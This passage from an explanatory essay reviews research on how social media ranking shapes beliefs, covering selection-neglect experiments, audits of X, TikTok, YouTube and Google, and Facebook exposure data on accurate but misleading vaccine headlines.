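The percentages are also less certain than they look. Each condition had only about 200 people, so every group of 100 contained roughly half of them, and drawing thousands of groups added no new evidence. Burton and colleagues avoided significance tests for this reason. By a rough calculation, one ranking would have to win about 97.5% of comparisons on a single topic to meet the usual standard for ruling out chance. An average over three topics is harder to judge because it can combine a clear win on one with a clear loss on another, and the effects varied widely by topic. With only three forecasts, a ranking could also do well because its posts happened to favour what later occurred.

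The experiment also doesn't measure selection neglect itself, because participants didn't know how the ranking had chosen their posts, so there was no correct adjustment to compare theirs with. It does suggest that three posts can be enough to change people's stated beliefs. ROC HCI's *Can Randomness Fix Social Media?* describes a similar pattern in another series of experiments, where people's beliefs often moved towards views they saw repeatedly. Adding some random posts to the recommendations increased the variety of what they saw.

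### Do laboratory tasks exaggerate neglect?

Real users have advantages that these participants lacked. Most have some idea that feeds are selective, and they can look elsewhere. They may also know a subject well enough to guess what is missing. For example, someone who has taken a medicine without trouble and never posted about it has reason to suspect that others have done the same.

However, knowing that a source is selective doesn't seem to be enough. Enke's participants knew the exact selection rule and still showed about half the maximum neglect. The Valencia students who knew that some draws were hidden did no better than those who didn't. Telling the Valencia students the full rule removed the bias, but users of a feed get at best something like a general warning that some posts are hidden.

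People also neglect selection in more realistic tasks. Brundage and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Lifchits and colleagues, in which people bet on whether a start-up would succeed. Participants first saw examples of successful companies whose founders had either all graduated from college or all dropped out, and they knew that the researchers had picked the examples that way. The examples should have had little or no influence, but they strongly affected the bets. In a 2009 study, Koehler and Mercer found that both experts and novices responded to advertisements for a company's best investment funds as if the company had chosen the funds at random. People adjusted better when the advertisement mentioned that the company ran 30 funds and was showing two. This cue was more specific than a general warning because it told readers how much they were not seeing.

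Laboratory tasks may understate the problem in one respect, because Enke deliberately made the correction easy, and neglect increased as the arithmetic became harder. A feed mixes subjects, repeats stories in different words and gives no count of what it left out. But Burton and colleagues made people respond to every post, if only by passing, and asked for their views immediately afterwards. Someone who scrolls past the same posts at home may hardly notice them, so the experiment could easily overstate how much a feed changes beliefs.

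The strongest part of the objection is that people can look elsewhere, which none of these experiments allowed. A good independent source can outweigh a slanted feed, as the earlier calculation showed. But people have to doubt the feed before they will check it, and the Valencia students who didn't know the rule were as confident as those who did. In an earlier version of Enke's experiment, participants saw two other people's estimates and could then revise their own. Most left their own estimates largely unchanged, even when the others disagreed.

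López-Pérez and colleagues propose that when news media cover an unusual event, they also report how often such events happen. If a post about a drug reaction gave the reaction's frequency, readers would not have to infer it from the posts they happened to see and then correct for what they were not shown.

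## Audits: what ranking adds to and removes from real feeds

In Burton and colleagues' experiment, the rankings selected from twelve posts that the researchers already had. On a live platform, auditors first have to collect the feeds. Some copy the posts in real users' ranked feeds and compare them with a baseline, usually the same users' chronological feeds. Others set up test accounts, often called sock puppets, with certain interests or a political leaning and record what the recommender shows each account.

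### What each design can miss

A real user's feed reflects years of follows and likes that no new account can imitate. But auditors can study only the people who volunteer, and they can't easily tell why two volunteers' feeds differ. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) describes a circularity, since researchers infer a user's politics from the same likes and clicks that the platform uses to personalise the feed.

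Ranking also influences the chronological baseline. Over time, people follow accounts they found through the ranked feed, and posters learn to write what it promotes. Some of the ranking's effect is therefore present in both feeds, and comparing them can't detect it.

Test accounts let researchers control everything the platform knows about a user, but the accounts' behaviour is artificial. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), accounts passively watched many partisan election videos, but TikTok's recommendations did not become meaningfully partisan. Passive watching had given TikTok too little information, but researchers who stopped there could have concluded that it hardly personalises politics.

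Morosini and colleagues tried to make test accounts more lifelike by having a language model run 1,120 of them on X. They gave the model a description of a person, based on US Census data and a Pew Research Center classification of political types. For each post, the model chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. This is more realistic than a fixed script, but the results still depend on how well the model imitates the person described.

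### Anger and hostility on Twitter

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared two feeds for each of 806 US Twitter users recruited in February 2023. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets in each user's ranked feed, covering the screen while it worked. The researchers also downloaded the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then answered questions about all of the roughly 20 tweets, with the two feeds mixed in random order.

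The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations. Partisanship is the strength of a tweet's political leaning in either direction.

| Outcome, as judged by the users | Difference in the ranked feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
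| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |

Ranked tweets also expressed more sadness and anxiety, and they made readers feel slightly more of both. They made readers slightly happier too (0.12), so they were more emotional in general, not just gloomier. Milli and colleagues planned these comparisons in advance, and the results held after they corrected for testing 26 outcomes. A language model that labelled the tweets independently gave similar results.

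The differences look smaller as simple shares. In the ranked feeds, 62% of political tweets expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feeds. For hostility towards an out-group, the shares were 46% and 38%. The odds that a political tweet was angry were 62 to 38 in the ranked feeds and 52 to 48 in the chronological feeds, which gives a selection ratio of about 1.5. The ratio for hostile tweets is about 1.4. Both ratios reflect the strangers' tweets that the ranked feed adds, as well as any change in the order of tweets from followed accounts.

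Tweets from the other side made up 16% of the political content in the ranked feeds, compared with 11% in the chronological feeds, while the share from the reader's own side hardly changed. The ranked feeds were therefore not filter bubbles. After seeing more of their opponents, readers liked them less, much as we would expect from Lazar's argument.

That change in feeling was an immediate reaction to single tweets and may not last. The participants were also younger than Twitter users generally and more likely to be Democrats. Twitter has since replaced its prediction model and changed its weights, so the exact figures apply to early 2023.

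### What users say they want

Milli and colleagues also asked users, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see more like it. Overall, users rated the ranked tweets slightly higher than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but among political tweets they preferred the chronological ones, by 0.18.

The researchers used these answers to build a third feed for each user. They gave each tweet 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and took the ten highest-scoring tweets from the 20 or so available. The tweets in this feed expressed more happiness and less anger, partisanship and hostility than those in the ranked feed.

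Most of the improvement on politics came from showing fewer tweets by the reader's opponents. The feed contained less hostility towards the reader's own group, but about as much towards the opponents as before. It also had no significantly different effect on what readers thought of either group. A user who asked for such a feed might well enjoy it more but learn less about what opponents think.

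Milli and colleagues found that a small change could greatly reduce hostile content without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side. When several tweets had the same score, they ranked the less hostile ones first instead of choosing at random. They had only about 20 tweets per user to rank, half of which Twitter had already picked for engagement. A platform could choose from thousands, perhaps including civil posts by opponents that users would be glad to see.

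Surveys about feeds in general give a different impression from ratings of single tweets. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that 46% of Americans prefer chronological feeds and 26% prefer algorithmic ones, but the heaviest users prefer algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%. In another YouGov poll, adults under 30 preferred algorithmic feeds by 51% to 30%, although the public as a whole preferred chronological ones by about two to one.

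Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) suggests that frequent users adapt to the algorithm and learn to like it. The survey can't distinguish this from the reverse explanation, that people who already like ranked feeds spend more time on them.

Users' behaviour is clearer evidence in favour of ranking. Milli and colleagues cite Twitter's own randomised tests, in which the ranked feed increased the time people spent on the platform. Jonathan Stray, a co-author of the earlier work on measuring amplification, told Tech Policy Press that engagement ranking also helps to keep users over the long term, and that someone who returns for months or years is probably getting something out of it. But he added that engagement and quality often seem to be negatively correlated. Young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) also distinguished the news posts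 that attract engagement from those they thought an ideal feed would put first.

### Users' values and the values X amplifies

A user can want to see a post for many reasons, so researchers have also tried to compare feeds with something more stable, such as users' values. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*) used a standard psychological list of 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition, achievement and security. They recruited 715 US users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Each user filled in a survey about their values and installed an extension that collected both their ranked and their chronological feeds.

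Epstein and colleagues then used a language model they had trained on human judgements to label the values each post expressed. They estimated which values made a post more likely to appear in the ranked feed, considering only posts from accounts the user followed. The comparison by Milli and colleagues also included posts from strangers.

X favoured posts that expressed conformity, security and tradition. It demoted posts about caring for others and posts about personal power and achievement. The researchers used a rank correlation to compare this with what users cared about. The correlation is 1 if two lists put the values in the same order, −1 if the orders are exactly opposite, and 0 if they are unrelated.

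Users' own values had an average correlation of 0.302 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, so people had chosen accounts that broadly suited them. Their correlation with the values X amplified was weak but negative, at −0.150. It should be positive if the system learns what each user likes, as it is supposed to.

The correlation was −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans. In a replication, it was −0.199 for Democrats and +0.037 for Republicans. The evidence that X amplifies values that conflict with its users' own is therefore fairly solid for Democrats but doubtful for Republicans.

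Democratic and Republican users both thought the ranking matched their values better than it did, with perceived correlations of 0.031 and 0.162 respectively. People who are wrong about which way a feed leans will have trouble correcting for it.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), a re-ranking experiment, gives some further support. Users of X configured feeds around values they chose, and the order of posts in these feeds was uncorrelated with that in their existing feeds.

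### What does a reply signal?

Epstein and colleagues think replies may explain the mismatch. If Democrats reply to posts whose values they reject, the recommender may treat those replies as a sign of interest and show them more such posts, which draw more replies. To check this, the researchers recorded what users engaged with in the 24 hours after installing the extension.

| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
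|---|---|---|
| Posts the user reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |
| Posts the ranking amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |

Replies clearly differ from likes and reposts, but correlations this close to zero don't show that people reply mainly to posts they object to. The correlations are also based on very little data, since only about 65 (6.8%) of the 961 reactions, which came from 149 people, were replies. Epstein and colleagues say their explanation still needs a causal test.

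Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) goes further than the paper by reporting that users engage more with content they disagree with. Likes and reposts made up over 90% of recorded reactions, and both went mostly to posts that matched the user's values.

Given the new figures, it is risky for a platform to treat a reply as a request for more of the same, whether the person wrote it in anger or after reflection. The figures neither support nor refute Li and Gao's view that replies are a sign of thought, because they don't measure how thoughtful the replies were, and people can write a careful reply to a post they reject.

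Li and Gao's main result doesn't depend on the repliers' mood, because reliable sources drew a larger share of replies in their data and their formula would favour those sources for that reason. If many replies are angry, though, there is less reason to expect the same pattern on other subjects or after posters have adapted to the new formula.

X has concluded that angry replies were a problem. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, who called the model that predicts replies the largest contributor to "ragebait" in feeds. Bier said that X gave predicted replies to friends' posts a 15-fold boost in July 2026 and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The boost is only fourfold in the August weights. The claim about ragebait comes from inside the company, and Epstein's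 data are too old to test it.

### Party and elections

Audits of Twitter and X have mostly found that ranking helps the right. The best-known result came from inside the company, where Ferenc Huszár and colleagues used a randomly chosen control group that Twitter had long kept on the chronological feed. They reported in 2022 that ranking amplified right-leaning politicians and news outlets overall. Random assignment rules out the possibility that different kinds of people had chosen the two feeds, and outside auditors can't reproduce it on this scale.

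Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, found a smaller shift in the same direction during the 2022 US midterm elections. They set up 20 test accounts, each initially following one Senate candidate. Every day the accounts followed more people, either ones their existing contacts had retweeted or ones Twitter suggested. The accounts never liked or posted anything. Twitter restricted two accounts, leaving 18 for the analysis.

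Ranking moved the feeds of left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning accounts slightly to the right. The politics of the people an account followed had a much larger effect. Ranking also increased the share of tweets about false or misleading election stories for neutral and right-leaning accounts, but not for left-leaning ones.

Duskin and colleagues found that accounts saw fewer links to low-quality sites in their ranked feeds. For left-leaning and neutral accounts, however, those sites made up a larger share of the links in the ranked feed. The ranked feed is therefore preferable for limiting the number of bad links, but perhaps not for keeping the remaining links representative.

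Other audits of Twitter differ on how ranking affects the quality of sources. Duskin and colleagues cite one in which ranking showed people less news, but from slightly more trustworthy sources, and another in which both major news brands and junk sites gained exposure. Li and Gao cite more recent audits in which X amplified low-credibility content. Some of these differences probably arise because the audits were done at different times and the company kept changing the system.

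Morosini and colleagues' AI-run accounts were active from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November. They received more than 200,000 posts, split between the ranked and chronological feeds. The table shows each kind of post's share of the chronological feed and how far ranking raised or lowered that share. An asterisk marks a change that could easily be due to chance.

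| Kind of post | Share of chronological feed | Change, all accounts | Change, left-leaning accounts | Change, right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |

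The changes are relative. For example, toxic posts rose from 3.9% of the feed to about 5.4%. The share of right-leaning posts increased for both left- and right-leaning accounts, so X was not simply showing each side more of what it agreed with. Gauthier and colleagues found a shift in the same direction in users' feeds in 2023.

The chronological feeds already contained 2.3 right-leaning posts for every left-leaning one, and ranking raised this to 3.0, an increase by a factor of about 1.3. Most of the imbalance came from which accounts were available to follow, which of them the test accounts followed, and how often those accounts posted.

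Left-leaning test accounts received far more toxic posts, much as Epstein and colleagues' reply loop would predict for Democrats. But the test accounts couldn't reply to posts, so their own angry replies can't explain this. X's algorithm might still have drawn on the replies of real users who resembled them, or treated it as a sign of interest when the test accounts opened reply threads.

A randomised study from Twitter's earlier years, which Duskin and colleagues also describe, found that ranking lowered the share of mildly abusive tweets, though people on the ranked feed saw more of them in total. Ranking by engagement therefore does not always produce the increase that Morosini and colleagues found.

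TikTok has no comparable chronological feed to serve as a baseline, so auditors compare accounts that mirror each other. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports 323 such experiments. The preprint, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), describes the procedure. Each week for 27 weeks, the team created 21 accounts located in New York, Texas or Georgia. Most accounts watched up to 400 videos favouring one party, then spent six days watching whatever TikTok recommended. Internet failures and TikTok's bot detection ended many runs early, and only 323 of the 567 runs met the researchers' standards.

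According to PsyPost, accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.5% more content aligned with their own party than Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts saw about 7.5% more content from the opposing side. Ibrahim told PsyPost that the skew consisted mainly of anti-Democratic videos shown to Democratic accounts, rather than a general surplus of Republican material.

The imbalance remained after the researchers adjusted for differences in likes, comments, shares, views and followers, so popularity alone is unlikely to explain it. But the researchers identified 75 Republican-aligned channels and 56 Democratic-aligned ones, so the recommender may have had more Republican material to choose from. The audit shows that TikTok treated the two kinds of account differently, but without a baseline it can't show how much of the difference ranking added. The researchers could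 label only videos with transcripts, less than a quarter of the total, but a large sample of the rest had a similar partisan mix.

*Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* notes that the same team's 2023 audit of YouTube found the opposite skew, a lean to the left in US political recommendations. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) used 100,000 test accounts and found that YouTube recommended videos matching an account's politics. As the accounts kept following the recommendations, the videos didn't become meaningfully more extreme, but a growing share came from conspiratorial or otherwise problematic channels, especially for right-leaning accounts.

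Engagement ranking therefore has no fixed political direction. The skew depends on the platform, the period, the posts available and the people reacting to them, so a rightward tilt on X is weak evidence of a similar tilt on YouTube.

### From anger to evidence

These audits classify posts by emotion, values, party or source. None of them compares the posts in people's feeds with the evidence on a factual question, such as whether a vaccine is safe or whether crime is rising. Duskin and colleagues' count of false election stories comes closest, but it measures accuracy rather than balance.

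An audit of that kind would compare the balance between the two sides in the ranked feed, in the candidate pool and in a systematic review of the research. This would separate the tilt that ranking adds from the tilt already present in what people post. Sorting posts by side would be harder than labelling anger, because a single post can report a real harm and also say that it is rare.

In the meantime, the figures for anger allow a rough calculation. Suppose ranking favours angry posts about a medicine by 1.5 to one, the ratio for political tweets in Milli and colleagues' data, and has no other preference. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that 60% of posts reporting harm are angry, compared with 20% of posts reporting no harm. The selection ratio in favour of harm is then

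(0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4) / (0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8) = 1.3 / 1.1 ≈ 1.18

If 40% of the evidence points to harm, and the pool of posts reflects it, about 44% of the feed will point to harm. Even if every post pointing to harm were angry and no other post was, the share would rise only to 50%. Both figures are much closer to 40% than the two thirds in the earlier example, where the ratio was 3.

The real ratio could be larger if ranking also favours alarming posts that aren't angry, or smaller if users dismiss those posts. But the mix of posts available to rank could easily matter more than either effect. With the tenfold difference in posting from the earlier example, 87% of the posts would point to harm before ranking. Applying the ranking's ratio of 1.18 would raise this to 89%.

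## Exposure records: accurate content that misleads, and the part played by users

The audits recorded what feeds contained, but they didn't measure whether accurate posts left anyone with a false belief. To estimate that, researchers need to know how many people saw each item and how much it changed their minds. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand combined the two measures in a 2024 paper in *Science*, using Facebook's records of views and their own experiments on headlines.

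### Vaccine headlines on Facebook

The paper covers links about COVID-19 vaccines from January to March 2021, early in the US rollout. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), the researchers first showed people headlines from 130 stories about the vaccines, some from mainstream outlets and some known to be false, and measured how each headline changed their intention to get vaccinated. *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (Allen, 2025) reports a total of 18,725 participants.

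A separate group rated the headlines for qualities such as plausibility and political leaning. The only quality that reliably predicted a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine harms people's health. According to CIDRAP's *Study*, a report from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, this held independently of any effect of the headline's truthfulness.

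The researchers then used crowd ratings and a language-processing model to predict the effect of all 13,206 vaccine links that many people had seen on Facebook. Finally, they weighted each prediction by the link's views and averaged over about 233 million US users:

average effect per user = sum over all links of (views × predicted effect per view) / number of users

| | Links that fact-checkers flagged as false | Unflagged links that encouraged doubt about the vaccine |
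|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.7 million | Hundreds of millions |
| Predicted change in vaccination intentions, per user | −0.05 percentage points | −2.28 percentage points |

The unflagged links had about 46 times the effect of the flagged ones, even though each view of a flagged link lowered vaccination intentions more. The unflagged links must therefore have had more than 46 times as many views, or over 400 million. The flagged links' 8.7 million views average 0.037 per user, so a drop of 0.05 points implies about 1.3 points per view. This is close to the 1.5-point drop that false claims about the vaccine caused in the experiments.

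An unflagged link can still be inaccurate, because fact-checkers can review only some of what people post. Links to sites with low credibility ratings received 5.1% of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine links, about 16 times as many as flagged links did. Some of the 2.28 points may therefore come from falsehoods that nobody flagged. Flagging may also be part of the reason flagged links had few views. *Studied on social media*, a release from AAAS, the publisher of *Science*, notes that fact-checkers' flags had curbed the impact of conspicuous falsehoods. Without the flags, the gap might have been smaller.

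### A doctor's death

The most-viewed link was an accurate report from a mainstream newspaper, the *Chicago Tribune*. Gregory Michael, a doctor in Florida, died of a rare clotting disorder shortly after his first dose of the vaccine. The headline began "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine" and added that the CDC, the US public health agency, was investigating. The link received 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. Your Local Epidemiologist's *How should we address stories of death after vaccination?* puts its reach at one in five US Facebook users.

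The headline suggests that the vaccine killed him. The article said the cause was uncertain, but most people on social media probably never click through to read it. A medical examiner later ruled the vaccine's role inconclusive, according to WebJosh's *Vaccine-Skeptical News Article Was Facebook's Most Popular Post Earlier This Year*, and the newspaper updated its story to say so.

Readers also needed to know how many vaccinated people would have died anyway. Among a million people who each have a 0.5% chance of dying within a year, about 190 will die in any given fortnight. Readers needed to know the risk of staying unvaccinated too. Those Nerdy Girls' *What do we know about Dr. Gregory Michael's death* points out that 33 people in Florida died of COVID-19 on the same day as Michael.

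*RCMN* (2026) treats a message as misleading to the extent that it encourages an interpretation other than the one the evidence and context support, even if every statement in it is true. The headline would count as an "unsupported inference" in the paper's list of mechanisms. But the definition applies to one message at a time, so it could miss items that mislead only in combination, like the patient's ten posts.

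### How far to trust the estimate

Allen, Watts and Rand predicted intentions to get vaccinated, and people don't always do what they intend. VaccineNation's *study investigates facebook vaccine misinformation* quotes their estimate that about 3 million more Americans would have been vaccinated if nobody had seen the sceptical links. A drop of 2.28 percentage points among 233 million users is 5.3 million people, so the estimate implies that a little over half of the lost intentions would have led to a vaccination.

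The average user viewed vaccine links about 12 times in those three months. Adding up the effects of those views requires stronger assumptions, namely that a fifth alarming headline is as persuasive as the first, and that a headline has the same effect on someone scrolling through a feed as on someone answering a survey about vaccines. If either assumption is wrong, the total could be well below 2.28 points. The researchers call their figure a lower bound because the data cover only links, not videos, photos or text posts. That is a good reason to think they missed some sceptical content, but it doesn't correct for errors in the two assumptions.

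A view count is limited as evidence about ranking, mainly because it combines the effects of everyone's choices. An editor wrote the headline, the newspaper posted it, users shared it and Facebook's algorithm placed it in feeds. Without a baseline such as a chronological feed, nobody can tell how many of the 54.9 million views the ranking added.

### True articles in support of false stories

Users do some of this selecting themselves. In *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news* (2025), Goel, Green and colleagues examined how people use accurate articles to support misleading stories. They collected tweets posted between May 2018 and November 2021 by more than 1.6 million US Twitter users matched to voter records. They kept the roughly 420,000 news links that at least 20 of these users had shared.

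The researchers paired articles from outlets that regularly publish false content with articles from reliable outlets and counted how many users shared both. Two popular articles will have many sharers in common by chance, so the researchers adjusted the counts for each article's popularity. Mainstream articles in the top 1% of the resulting scores formed the "co-shared" group. The comparison group consisted of articles from the same outlets, excluding any in the top 5%.

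Software then reduced every text to short "narratives" of who does what to whom, such as "vaccine kill people". Goel and colleagues compiled over 27,000 narratives that recurred in articles from the unreliable outlets or appeared in claims that fact-checkers had rated false. Co-shared mainstream articles contained an average of 0.94 of these narratives, compared with 0.58 in comparison articles. Right-leaning articles contain more of them in general, which accounts for some of the gap. After the researchers adjusted for the politics of each article's audience, the odds that a co-shared article contained such narratives were still 1.24 times those for a comparison article.

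One of their examples, from a year after the main data end, is the *Washington Post* headline "Vaccinated people now make up a majority of covid deaths". It was true, but people who shared anti-vaccine articles also shared it unusually often. To use invented numbers, if 80% of people are vaccinated and the vaccine cuts the risk of death by 70%, then for every 20 deaths among the unvaccinated there will be 80 × 0.3 = 24 among the vaccinated, or 55% of the total. We would expect a majority like this from an effective vaccine that most people have taken, but it can easily look like evidence that the vaccine fails. The newspaper later changed the headline.

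Goel and colleagues looked more closely at nine vaccine articles from liberal outlets and found that three had at least mildly misleading headlines. They also found that users had shared old reports of particular vaccine failures to make a point about current vaccines. A reader who saw only the headline and the accompanying tweet could miss the date.

An article can match a narrative on the list without being misleading. One of the most common narratives found only in the co-shared group was "russian hack dnc", about the theft of emails from the Democratic National Committee in 2016. Official investigators concluded that Russia did hack the committee. The narrative is on the list because unreliable outlets kept discussing it, often to deny it, and the software didn't distinguish denial from assertion. The results therefore show that these articles share themes with false stories, but not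 how many people saw the articles or were misled by them. The shared themes fit the idea that people use the articles to support false claims.

### What Google shows and what people choose

If editors and users have already done so much selecting, ranking may add little. Researchers can test this by comparing what a platform shows people with what they pick. Robertson, Green and colleagues did so for Google Search during the 2018 and 2020 US elections (*Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, a 2022 preprint of a 2023 paper in *Nature*). Volunteers installed a browser extension that saved their Google results, and the researchers also collected records of the links the volunteers followed and the other sites they visited. The 2020 data included search results from 459 people and browsing histories from 688.

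Each news site had a score from −1 (only Democrats in a large Twitter panel shared it) to +1 (only Republicans did). The table shows the gap in average score between strong Republicans and strong Democrats.

| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News in the results Google showed them | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News links they followed from those results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All the news they visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

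In 2020, the gap in what Google showed was about as large as the difference between the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*. The gap in what people visited was closer to the difference between Fox News and Breitbart, a site further to the right. Search terms and characteristics such as age largely explained the small gap in results. Unreliable sites appeared on 0.72% of results pages in 2020 and made up 1.86% of all news visits, but the two percentages are not directly comparable because one counts pages and the other counts visits. In both years, the researchers found that strong Republicans visited more unreliable news than independents did, while any difference in what Google showed them disappeared after adjustment.

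This is good evidence against the idea that Google confines partisans to their own side. It is weaker evidence about feeds, which choose items without a query. The last row of the table includes articles that people reached through Facebook or another ranked feed, so it doesn't measure choice alone either. The order of search results also affects what people choose. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) reports that ranking mattered more than familiarity with an outlet in determining which news results people selected. It also found that outlets drew a politically broader audience through Google than through other routes, so in that respect ranking had a moderating influence.

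### YouTube with and without the user

YouTube is a better test because it recommends videos without a search query. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, a review in *Nature*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) cite browsing records in which 41% of views of far-right videos came through links on other sites and 36% came directly after another YouTube video.

Neither figure measures how many views the recommender caused. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of someone shopping for winter gloves on Amazon who clicks on a recommended hat. The shopper might have searched for a hat anyway, so counting clicks on recommendations exaggerates the recommender's influence. The 41% may understate recommenders' influence, because the link on the other site might have come from a ranked feed.

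Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to separate the recommender from the user. They took the YouTube histories of 125 people from a panel of US desktop users. Of these, 32 watched mostly centrist news and 93 watched far-right news to varying degrees. For each person, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos in the same order, which gave YouTube identical evidence of their tastes. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The others followed fixed rules:

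- One always took the top video in the sidebar.
- One picked at random from the first 30 videos in the sidebar.
- One picked at random from the first 15 videos on the homepage.

The researchers took the average partisanship of the videos a real person watched and subtracted the average for a rule-following account. A positive difference means the person's videos were more partisan, on average, than those the recommender alone would have supplied. The average difference was positive for all three rules. It was small for centrists but large for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. The result was similar for people who mainly watched far-left content.

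A second experiment tested how quickly YouTube adapts to a change of taste. Accounts watched 30 far-right videos and then switched to videos from a centrist's history. After about 30 centrist videos, the sidebar recommendations looked like those for a centrist. The homepage also became neutral on average, but a few far-right videos still appeared there after 90.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewing mostly reflects people's own preferences and that recommendations, if anything, moderate it. But their comparison doesn't show what people would have watched if YouTube had made no recommendations. The real histories include videos that people found through the recommender, so the comparison counts its past influence as the user's preference. Real users also choose which recommendations to follow. An account that picks at random from a sidebar of 27 moderate videos and three extreme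 ones would mostly get moderate videos, but the same sidebar would still help a user who wants the extreme ones.

The results apply to desktop viewing after 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm to reduce borderline content. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) tests whether visits to news sites that use Google's services affect YouTube's recommendations. If they do, a match between what people read elsewhere and what they watch on YouTube could come partly from the recommender, not only from their own tastes.

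### A small minority, but of what?

Budak and colleagues make a broader argument. They say that public debate exaggerates how much false and extreme content people see, blames algorithms too much and pays too little attention to demand. Most people see very little of this content, and a few see a great deal:

- During the 2016 US election, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites.
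- In the second half of 2020, 6.3% of YouTube users accounted for 79.8% of exposure to extremist channels.
- Between 2016 and 2019, fewer than 1% of Americans consumed 85% of vaccine-sceptical content.

Sharing is even more concentrated. In a study of 664,391 registered voters on Twitter, described in the AAAS release, 2,107 people shared 80% of the fake news during the 2020 election. *Measuring the co-evolution of online engagement with (mis)information and its visibility* (2025) reports that a minority of Twitter users create most misleading content but a majority consume it. This is compatible with concentrated exposure, because the paper classes everyone who isn't a creator as a consumer and doesn't count how much each of them saw.

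Some researchers dispute that the problem is small. Scientific American describes a vigorous academic debate, including a commentary in *Nature* that calls online misinformation a bigger threat to democracy than people think.

The concentration figures, though, are of very little use for studying accurate content that misleads, because most of them come from lists of unreliable websites or extreme channels. Such lists, like Li and Gao's website ratings, would not pick out the article about the doctor's death. *False memories to fake news* (2026) objects that studies based on these lists ignore that propagandists and public relations firms work mostly between truth and falsehood. Budak and colleagues acknowledge that the lists miss false articles from trustworthy sites.

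The vaccine study suggests that exposure to accurate but misleading articles can follow a very different pattern. Before the pandemic, under 1% of Americans consumed most vaccine-sceptical content, but in early 2021 a single accurate headline reached about a fifth of Facebook's US users. Watts co-wrote both papers, which don't conflict because one is mainly about false and extreme content and the other covers anything that discouraged vaccination. But the vaccine study covers one subject for three months, and nobody has a comparable estimate for social media as a whole. Producing one would require researchers to judge what readers conclude from each item as well as whether it is true.

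### Does ranking follow taste or magnify it?

One reading of these studies is that people choose what they want and ranking follows. The Google and YouTube results support it most directly, along with a study of Parler, a social network popular with the far right. Budak and colleagues report that after Parler went offline following the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, its users moved to similar sites and overall consumption of fringe content didn't detectably change. Duskin and colleagues' audit of Twitter also fits this reading, because the accounts a user followed affected the feed's politics more than ranking did.

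The other reading is that ranking learns from people's choices and then magnifies them. Suppose 40% of the evidence about a medicine points to harm, and users click on findings of harm 1.2 times as readily as on others. If a recommender matched its selection to those clicks once, 44% of the feed would point to harm. Now suppose users' tastes stay the same, but the recommender keeps matching each new selection to the clicks on the last one. It would be 1.2 times as likely to select a finding of harm as any other finding after one round, 1.44 times after two and about 3 times after six, when two thirds of the feed would point to harm.

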